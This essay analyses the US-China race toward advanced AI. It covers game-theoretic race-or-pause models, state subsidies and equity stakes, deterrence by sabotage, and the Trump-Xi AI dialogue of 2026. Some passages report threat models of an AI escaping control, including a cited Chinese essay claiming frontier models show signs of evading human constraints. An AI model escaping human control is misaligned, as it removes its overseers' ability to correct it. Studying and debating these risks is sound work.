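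Between 1/3 and 0.4, the game is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A state that visibly commits to racing can force its rival to give way. Public money could serve as that commitment, much as a subsidy does in the Brander-Spencer model.

Now suppose a state owns shares in its leading AI company and so values winning at 130 instead of 100. Racing alone then brings 130 − 165p, and pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does only if p is above 0.55. The threshold at which a joint pause beats a joint race also rises, from 0.04 to about 0.09. The state might value a shared pause more too, because its company could go on selling its existing models. But even if that value also rises by 30%, to 52, pausing is best whatever the rival does only if p is above about 0.47, because the prize is larger while the catastrophe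 is no worse than before.

A pause breaks down if even one state values winning highly enough. At p = 0.45, two states that value winning at 100 both pause and get 40 each. If one of them instead values winning at 130, that state races alone and expects a payoff of about 56, while its rival expects −45.

Inspection can make cooperation worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.15, a state that cheats on a joint pause expects 77.5 if its rival never notices, but only 12.5 if the rival finds out in time and races too. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds about 58%. With a prize of 130, that threshold rises to about 82%. An agreement is therefore still possible when the prize is larger, but it requires much better inspection.

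### How dangerous is a lone racer?

The game assumes that one racer creates half as much risk as two. If a lone racer created the full risk p, pausing would never be the best reply to a rival that races, because it would give up the prize without making anyone safer. But if p were above 0.2, a state would prefer to pause when its rival paused. Each state would then do whatever it expected the other to do, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Cooperation in a trust dilemma is stable if each side is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

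Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, make the full-risk assumption. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Acceleration by either one imposes a cost c on both. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

*(½ − x) × (A − B) > c*

Here A is the value of being first, B the value of being second, and x the chance that a country developing normally still beats one that accelerates. If the cost is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in a trust dilemma.

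In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably a long way off and careful development earns good returns in the meantime, because each country has future profits to lose by provoking the other. If both think AGI is likely next year, the threat of later punishment loses most of its deterrent effect. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, extends such a game to risks that build up over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

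### The argument that racing defeats itself

Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue against a race from the same assumptions.

A decisive advantage would have to include the power to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw this coming would have good reason to attack the AI project's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with conventional weapons or a cyberattack in the hope of keeping the war limited. It could also steal the model and keep up if the project was easy to spy on, but if spying was difficult, it would have more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

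A state could avoid this danger if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, though the electricity use and construction would be hard to conceal. The rival might also hold back because it thought it could still win, but that would mean a very close race with no time for safety.

The winner would then face a second danger, losing control of its own AI. To overwhelm every other army and every competing AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, and the faster it improved, the less time its developers would have to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should expect a higher risk than someone who does not. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have an overwhelming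 advantage over everyone else in their own country. A democracy that raced to protect itself from a dictatorship might not remain a democracy after it won.

Katzke and Futerman therefore consider the race a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1. Racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint pays when:

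*10q > 2q + (1 − q), or q > 1/9*

Each state needs only about 11% confidence in the other, so even very imperfect inspections could be enough. But this figure is low because of the assumption that winning alone is worth a fifth as much as peace. In the race-or-pause game, if a lone racer creates the full risk, a state would need about 54% confidence at p = 0.3 and 22% at p = 0.5.

Someone who doubts that AI is hard to control would reject these payoffs. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, traces the popular case for racing to the belief that a rival's AI would be worse than one's own. A government that strongly believed this, and trusted its own engineers, could still rank winning above restraint. Katzke and Futerman have shown that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons to fear it, but not that every government would prefer to stop.

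Their hopes for inspection also look less realistic than they did in 2024. They argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which would set it apart from civilian AI. Since then, private companies have built enormous data centres to serve paying customers, so size alone no longer distinguishes such a project.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control would have to be for states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and winning the race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, how uncertain the technology is and how severe a catastrophe would be. The model expresses severity relative to the value of a safe victory, so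 a severity of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, the formulas give two cost thresholds. Below a cost of about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty in the winner-takes-all case lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be sure that it will win by racing.

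An agreement can be harder to reach when one state is ahead. If the lead is moderate and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 2, the leader pauses even if its rival races, but the rival races because racing while the leader pauses is its only real chance to catch up. The rival would join a pause only if the loss were above about 3.6.

In this model, a state that "pauses" can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of disaster. A mutual pause therefore replaces a reckless race with a perfectly safe one. A real moratorium would also delay the benefits and might end before anyone had found a safe method, so the true thresholds could be higher.

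Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. The polls are mainly American, and an institute with a modest budget is weak evidence that a government would give up a strategic advantage. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, so their reading of the political mood deserves some caution, though this does not affect the algebra.

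The threat of a worse catastrophe does not always make states hold back. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a 2025 model by Tan in which two players decide when to release a powerful AI. Both suffer the same expected damage whoever goes first, so it does not affect their choice between leading and following. Suppose that entering costs 10, the follower gets 20% of the AI's value, the release has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster does 100 in damage to each player. Going first is then better than following once the AI is worth about 21, but the leader expects a loss until it is worth about 47, so between those values both players race despite the expected loss.

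These models differ mostly in what one state's restraint achieves. Fear of catastrophe encourages a state to stop racing if stopping makes the catastrophe less likely. If its rival will build the same dangerous system anyway, the prospect of a worse catastrophe makes racing worse for everyone but doesn't give the state a reason to stop.

### The case for keeping a lead

Some people think the United States should race because a lead would let it be careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this view, because the leader in it takes more care as its lead grows. A developer three months ahead, for example, could spend up to three months on extra tests and still finish first.

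But the leader can use those months for testing only once, and only if it chooses to. Current public programmes also add little to a lead. By the earlier estimate, the Texas tax exemption might put an American developer 16 days ahead, which would allow 16 days of testing. If China's government responds with its own funding, even that lead could disappear.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* similarly argues that a country that gives up safety rules for speed would accept a lasting loss of safety in exchange for a lead that disappears within months, because AI capabilities spread so quickly. The gap between American and Chinese models has indeed stayed short, though a short lead would be worth more if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

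A leading state can also use its lead to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a deal in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard agrees not to develop a dangerous kind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a similar bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. When being first is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither very small nor very large. If they are nearly level, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up for little in return.

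The effect of a lead on a laggard that gets no such offer depends on how hostile the two are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. But earlier work by Stafford and others, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, found that a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. The value of a longer lead to the United States therefore depends partly on whether it can keep relations with China from getting worse.

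### Deterrence instead of a sprint

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would not let anyone keep such a lead for long. Schmidt and Wang are unlikely critics of a government-backed sprint for dominance, since both had pressed Washington to do more to compete with China. According to the summary in AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that built superintelligence would either control it, which would put rivals at that state's mercy, or lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Either way, rivals would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, for instance with cyberattacks.

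Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. A government that knew sabotage would follow might never start the sprint. In the race-or-pause game at p = 0.15, a lone racer expects a payoff of 77.5. If sabotage reduced that payoff to zero, about a 48% chance of sabotage would be enough to make a shared pause more attractive.

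A state-funded project could be especially vulnerable to attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that the need for tight security would push a government to concentrate its work in fewer places, which would make the project easier to destroy in one strike.

Deterrence is risky because a state may carry out its threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising way to slow both sides down, but questions whether it could stop progress permanently and warns of military escalation. If developers protected their systems well against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable. Better security at AI companies, which nearly everyone wants for other reasons, could therefore make deterrence less safe.

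In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. On this view, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts it as policy, and governments can only choose how stable to make it. The argument is plausible for a single secret project aimed at superintelligence. It is harder to apply to dozens of commercial data centres whose owners improve their models every few months, because a rival would have no clear moment to act.

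### What public money changes

Public ownership makes restraint harder by raising the prize, but the increase is probably much smaller than the jump from 100 to 130. The US government already takes 21% of company profits in tax. A 5% stake would give it a claim on 5% of the remainder, or about another 4% of pre-tax profits. Most of the value of winning would also come from military power and growth, which a government gains without owning shares. A stake could have a larger effect through politics, if officials who had praised an investment became reluctant to accept limits that would lower its price.

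Funding that makes racing faster also makes cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose in the RAND model that being first is worth 80 more than being second and that acceleration costs each country 20. If a country that develops normally has a 30% chance of winning against a rival that accelerates, the gain from accelerating is 16, which is less than the cost, and a joint slowdown is stable. If subsidies for the rival's acceleration cut that chance to 20%, the gain rises to 24, which exceeds the cost, and the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

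*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models subsidies for compute directly. Developers in the model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If two developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when more capable systems are much harder to make safe, and less likely otherwise. In one version, where performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute used for it, cheaper compute raises the risk if a 1% gain in performance makes safety more than 1% worse. Nobody has good measurements of this tradeoff for frontier models.

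A subsidy to one developer can increase or reduce safety, depending on its size. Jensen and colleagues find that if developers face a serious trade-off between safety and speed, a small subsidy can reduce safety, and so can helping a weaker developer catch up. A subsidy so large that nobody else can compete makes the winner very safe, because it no longer needs to hurry. Current public support for frontier developers is tiny compared with private spending, so it could do some harm, though the harm should be small. If a state offered a subsidy large enough to end the race, China would probably match it or, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, sabotage the project.

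Governments also affect how many racers there are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with μ = 2, enmity of 1 and open information, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. A country could add a team by funding its own frontier developer to avoid depending on foreigners. A national project that merged several companies would reduce the number of teams at home, but it might look so threatening abroad that the increase in enmity cancelled the benefit.

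State investment could leave rivals better or worse informed about each other. Grants, share purchases and parliamentary budgets leave public records, which can correct exaggerated fears about a rival, but military funding usually brings secrecy. The AI race may now be close and decisive enough that some secrecy about capabilities could reduce the risk, but it would also make it harder to prove that a project had stopped.

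## Has cooperation between the United States and China suffered from the spending?

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time. Between the first two meetings, Washington announced stakes in nine quantum computing companies and China's AI fund bought into DeepSeek. The talks did not fade as the programmes grew, which suggests that public spending did not simply crowd out cooperation, but the two governments might still have agreed on more if they had spent less.

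### Why public money might get in the way

A government may be reluctant to restrain a company it partly owns. China's tobacco industry is an extreme example, where the agency that regulates cigarettes and the company that makes nearly all of them are one organisation under two names. China joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2005 and gave this organisation a seat on the body responsible for implementing the treaty. Twenty years later, China still had no national law against smoking in indoor public places.

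No government appears to have had to choose yet between an AI agreement and its own shares in an AI company. Three days after the Intel deal in August 2025, Trump wrote that he would help companies that made such deals with the United States, which is roughly the attitude critics worry about. But Intel does not develop frontier models, and China's 0.28% stake in DeepSeek is worth far too little to sway Beijing. If OpenAI gave the US government a 5% stake, the government would own part of a company that an AI agreement might slow down.

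Politicians defend programmes that their states depend on. Senators from the states with nuclear missile bases have long resisted cuts there, and Congress has repeatedly barred the Air Force from going below 400 land-based missiles. Chip subsidies have similar defenders. In March 2025 Trump asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act, but four months later Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories. Trump signed the increase, so he may not have cared very much about repeal. Still, Chinese negotiators would have reason to doubt an American promise to cap chip subsidies, because Congress would have to keep it.

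Military funding also brings secrecy. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 came with a classified annex, as Singh points out in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026). China became more secretive about its subsidies because Washington attacked Made in China 2025 during the first tariff war. Chinese officials largely stopped using the name in public but kept supporting the same industries. To limit public funding by agreement, both governments would have to disclose spending that they now have reasons to hide.

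The Pentagon memo also refers to "the AI arms race" in a sentence about how to design computer systems. Singh objects that the memo treats the race as a settled fact. Officials who win a budget by describing a rival as a threat may find it awkward to sign an agreement with that rival. Congress has written its distrust of China into a spending law that, since 2011, has barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with the Chinese government unless the FBI first certifies that the work poses no security risk. No comparable restriction stopped American officials from discussing AI with China in 2026.

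Spending on self-sufficiency can also leave the two sides with less to trade. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager studied, the leader shares technology and the laggard refrains from pursuing a dangerous kind. Washington could offer better chips, but they are worth less to a government that is funding its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that Chinese companies may buy, to China's efforts to build its own supply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is probably the most realistic way that state investment has already made a deal harder, though neither side appears to have proposed exchanging chips for limits on AI.

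### Why it might help

A government that controls its companies and agencies can make promises on their behalf. In September 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, found far fewer Chinese break-ins over the following months, which suggests that Beijing could restrain its hackers when it wanted to. But the report also found that the decline had begun more than a year before the promise, and by 2018 American officials were complaining about Chinese hacking again.

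China fell short of its commitments under the trade deal of January 2020, even though many of the buyers were state-owned. It had promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated in 2022 that China had bought less than 60% of everything it had committed to buy. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall.

State investment adds little to the control Beijing already has over AI companies. Chinese officials kept H200 chips from ByteDance and Tencent through import approvals, which did not require owning shares. Washington has much less power to make OpenAI or Anthropic stop training a model, and a passive 5% stake would not change that. Government control also does not always reassure the other side, because a government that can stop its companies could secretly order one of them to continue.

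Public money could also make a weaker state more willing to negotiate by helping it catch up. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number of long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer, refused. It kept building until it had about as many land-based missiles as the United States, and talks on limits opened in November 1969.

Hints of the same reasoning appear in China today. In a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that Beijing has seen calls to slow AI development as attempts to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating. Someone who thinks this way will want to catch up before discussing limits.

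Weaker states sometimes propose limits on a technology while they are still behind in it. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union proposed banning them. China has likewise asked for international AI rules while it is behind, perhaps because strict rules would hold back the leader more.

China is also much closer to the United States in models than in chips. If a state bargains only where it is nearly equal to its rival, China might accept rules on how models behave long before it accepts a limit on compute.

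### Who signed what from 2023 to early 2026

The first large AI safety summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Both the United States and China signed its declaration, which said that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. Since then, the two countries have seldom both signed a summit's declaration.

| Meeting | Subject of the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
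| **Bletchley Park**, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable AI | Signed | Signed |
| **Seoul AI summit**, May 2024 | Safety testing and risk thresholds | Signed | Took part but did not sign |
| **Seoul summit on military AI**, September 2024 | Responsible military use | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| **Biden–Xi meeting in Lima**, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
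| **Paris AI summit**, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed |
| **A Coruña summit on military AI**, February 2026 | Responsible military use | Declined | Declined |

The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. They issued no joint statement and did not meet in that format again under Biden. They cooperated more at the United Nations, where in 2024 each co-sponsored a nonbinding General Assembly resolution on AI that the other had drafted.

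In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to leave that decision to a machine, and it came with no way to verify it. The Commerce Department had made TSMC's $6.6 billion grant final only a day earlier, so even a very large and public chip subsidy did not prevent a statement of this kind. Washington still announced new chip controls 16 days after the meeting.

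Three months later, in Paris, the new American administration refused to sign the summit's declaration. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain did not sign either, partly because it thought the declaration included too little on national security. A government might therefore refuse for reasons other than rivalry with China.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, three days after the White House published its strategy for winning the AI race. Washington was not interested, and in September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The proposal could have been a sincere offer, a bid for influence among countries that the American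 strategy had left out, or both.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 included talk of AI guardrails, but the leaders signed nothing on the subject, as Stan recalled in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The two governments were not on friendly terms. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists recent American sanctions on three Chinese suppliers of satellite images, as well as a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

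Chinese and American observers interpreted the visit differently. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought it had helped make relations over AI more pragmatic. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. If so, China had a reason to be agreeable about AI even if it wasn't worried about the technology.

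Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the first written result, although the leaders' public positions were still far apart. At the White House on September 24, Xi called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Two days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

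The White House published its own version, which differs only slightly from the Chinese one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both. The two countries promise another exchange "in" November in the Chinese text and "by" November in the American one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

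The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump in 2026, more than two years after their AI talks in Geneva. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) mistakenly describes the 2026 session as the first between the two countries.

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Wang Zhiyuan noted in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, that the two governments had not settled who decides when an incident seriously threatens national security, and that Beijing had not clearly said who would answer.

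A hotline also depends on both governments answering calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Regular meetings of the dialogue could therefore matter more than the hotline.

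The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 produced larger claims but less in writing. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The next day Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. He counted this agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. But neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), and Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it.

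China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to keep AI always under human control. It does not mention joint guardrails or military decisions, and Trump's reported remarks are about Taiwan and relations between the two countries. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments wrote it down, so neither can easily deny having made it. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, but Bessent's description is the only public evidence of what it contains.

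### Signals in the other direction

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders there that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He objected particularly to global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government that rejects global rules can still make a deal with one rival, but it is hard to see how Trump could accept strict limits on American developers under either.

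The American rule on chips for overseas data centres took effect on the same day. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts who spoke to CNA thought the new curbs would test the truce between the two countries. The US government evidently saw no contradiction between discussing safety with Xi and cutting off compute that Chinese developers had been renting.

Chinese officials sounded more worried about AI in November than in September. When American warnings about AI destroying humanity multiplied in September, China dismissed them as "fearmongering". The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that put deepfakes and influence operations first and did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke reported in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026). In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay on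 global AI governance warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The Qiushi essay gives Beijing a reason to want limits on both countries. It could also persuade Chinese leaders that they cannot leave the most powerful systems to the Americans, in which case they might spend more.

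### Would less spending have meant more cooperation?

Talks and spending grew together, which counts against the idea that a government must give up one to have the other. But this could happen even if spending did harm, provided that something else was pushing both up. Growing alarm about AI is an obvious candidate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

*cooperation = 2 × alarm − spending*

Suppose alarm rises from 2 to 6, governments respond by raising spending from 2 to 5, and cooperation rises from 2 to 7. If spending had stayed at 2, cooperation would have reached 10. Someone who saw only that spending and cooperation both rose would conclude that the spending was harmless or even helpful, although it left cooperation 3 points lower than it would have been.

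There is some evidence that alarm brought the two governments together. Wang Zhiyuan relays a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

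CNN published the story on September 18. Two days later Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for eight hours. Wang Zhiyuan suggests that the incident channel resulted from the scare. But in May Trump had invited Xi to visit Washington on September 24, so negotiators would probably have met that week anyway. Neither government has publicly connected the channel with the ship.

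Alarm can also encourage competition. Bessent told CNBC that keeping American developers ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers. He defended the agreement on military AI in the same interview, so one official can support both competition and cooperation.

Trade explains the timing of the talks at least as well as alarm does. The officials who negotiated on AI in New York were mainly trade negotiators. The September list also extended the trade truce, under which both governments had suspended some of their newest export controls. That suspension is the closest they have come to restraining their competition over chips, and they agreed to it to end a dispute over tariffs and rare earths. Greer said that American chip controls were not on the September agenda. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily end too,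 whatever either government was spending.

Domestic politics and Taiwan have mattered too. The United States signed most international AI texts until a change of president, then began refusing them. By then it had already awarded most of the CHIPS Act grants. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. When Chinese officials raised American AI policy in the Geneva talks, they complained about restrictions. If American industrial policy has damaged cooperation, export controls are more likely than grants to be the cause.

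The agreements discussed so far (a dialogue, an incident channel and a promise to keep humans involved) leave both governments free to build as much as they like. Public spending is likely to do the most harm to agreements that would limit chips, compute or the funding itself, because those would shrink programmes that companies, regions and officials have come to rely on. The United States and China have no such agreement. But they had none before 2022 either, when both were spending less on chips, so its absence is poor evidence that the spending is to blame.

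The original hotline is a reason not to read too much into the new channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but both kept adding missiles for years and did not agree to limit them until 1972.

Trump and Xi may meet again in 2026 after Shenzhen, since in September they said they intended to attend each other's summits, including the G20 meeting that the United States is hosting in December. The two militaries have also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Either the G20 meeting or the memorandum would be a natural place to put the understanding on military AI in writing, and neither government would have to give up a chip factory to do so.

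## Can public funding be arranged so that it feeds rivalry less?

The US and Chinese governments show no sign of ending public support for chips and AI, but they could still choose what to fund and what to promise each other about that funding. Governments have tried most of the obvious ideas in other industries.

### Limits on subsidies

Two governments could agree to cap what they spend. In the Brander-Spencer example, in which each government subsidises one exporter, a partial cap brings much of the benefit of a complete ban and is easier to keep:

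| Agreed limit on each subsidy | Gain to each if both comply | Gain to a government that breaks the limit alone | Gain to the other government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| **1** | 14.4 | 15.1 | 10.3 |
| **2** | 12.4 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| **No agreement** | 11.5 | – | – |

With a limit of 1, cheating brings an extra 0.7 instead of 2, and costs the other side about 4 instead of 7. But these losses cover only profits, and a government that fears falling behind in military technology would mind being cheated much more.

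*Industrial policy and the WTO* (Bown, 2023) describes the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a way for large countries to escape a prisoner's dilemma. Since 1995 its members have banned subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic parts. A government can challenge most other subsidies only if they harm its own industry. If it wins, it may raise tariffs until the subsidy ends.

These rules have worked on chips at least once. In March 2004 the United States complained that China refunded part of its value-added tax on domestically made chips. Four months later China agreed to end the refunds. They were easy to prove because they were in China's published tax rules.

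Most subsidies are harder to challenge. According to Bown, companies with business in China may be afraid to help, a win brings no compensation for past harm, and proof of harm can take years to appear. By then the subsidised factory has been built. Other members challenged Chinese subsidies only 16 times between 2001 and 2019. Japan and South Korea never challenged the shipbuilding subsidies, although about 70% of the growth that Chinese shipyards gained from the subsidies of 2006–13 came at the two countries' expense. Since December 2019, a government that loses a case has also been able to stall the ruling by appealing, because the United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges.

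WTO rules also exist to protect trade, so they barely restrict the subsidies that matter most in an arms race. For example, a state-funded data centre that trains a secret military model takes no sales from any company.

The 1986 US-Japan chip agreement did not limit research subsidies. In 1992, however, the United States and the European Community capped direct government support for a new airliner at 33% of its development cost. The aircraft agreement lasted twelve years, until the United States withdrew and took its complaint about Airbus to the WTO.

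The European Union has much stricter rules for its own members. A government must get the European Commission's approval for most large subsidies, and the Commission can order it to recover illegal ones with interest. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that Ireland had to collect €13 billion from Apple, after the Irish government had fought the order for years. The system works because member states accept the authority of the Commission and the EU courts. The United States and China seem very unlikely to accept anything similar.

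Outside pressure weakened even these rules. Rickard (2025), in *Tariffs versus Subsidies*, recounts how the Commission gave governments more freedom to subsidise after the American programmes of 2022. Britain, which has its own rules, raised the threshold for a mandatory review from £10 million to £25 million after the American tariffs of 2025. Friendly countries find it hard to limit their own subsidies while a large outsider spends freely.

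The most encouraging precedent comes from export credits, the loans and guarantees governments use to help their exporters win foreign customers. Since 1978, a group of mostly rich countries has followed the Arrangement, a gentlemen's agreement hosted by the OECD that sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods. The OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) records that participants raised the minimum rates in 1983, restricted the use of foreign aid to win contracts in 1987 and 1991, and agreed on minimum fees for risk in 1997. The Arrangement relies on a few numbers that governments can check loan by loan. Participants also have a legal reason to comply, because credits that follow the interest-rate rules are exempt from the WTO's ban on export subsidies.

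The absence of China and India has undermined the OECD Arrangement on export credits, according to Global Trade Review's *OECD Arrangement participants fail to clinch modernisation deals*. Even so, the share of export credits on the Arrangement's terms rose from 58% in 2016 to 80% in 2025, according to the *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition* by EXIM, the American export-credit agency. Only half of all longer-term official support, which totalled $197.2 billion in 2025, was on those terms, but most of the other half was for purposes the Arrangement doesn't cover, such as foreign investment.

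Still, the Arrangement has never restrained the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2012 the two governments began talks on wider rules that would also cover China, but Western participants suspended the talks in 2020 without a result. The Arrangement's members loosened their own rules in 2023, raising the maximum repayment term from 8.5 or 10 years to 15. EXIM now has a programme to match Chinese offers in ten fields, including AI and semiconductors.

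New limits on subsidies are still possible. In 2022, after two decades of talks, WTO members agreed to stop subsidising illegal fishing and the fishing of overfished stocks. They held their first review under the agreement in October 2026, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). Broader reform looks much harder. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found many ideas in that month's talks, but little prospect of agreement so far.

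### Support through state banks and funds

A spending cap requires each side to know what the other spends, and many governments do not report it. By October 30, 2026, 93 WTO members had not submitted the subsidy reports due in June 2025, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). China was among the 73 that had, but such reports can omit much.

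Cheap loans are one reason. If a state bank lends a chipmaker $10 billion at 3% and a private bank would have charged 6%, the subsidy is $300 million a year, but it appears in no budget because no ministry pays anything. If Beijing insisted that a private bank would have charged 4%, the estimate would fall to $100 million. An inspector would struggle to disprove this because the state owns most of China's large banks. The OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* found that from 2010 to 2022 the largest of these banks charged companies on average only 0.2 percentage points more than the official benchmark, which leaves little allowance for risky borrowers.

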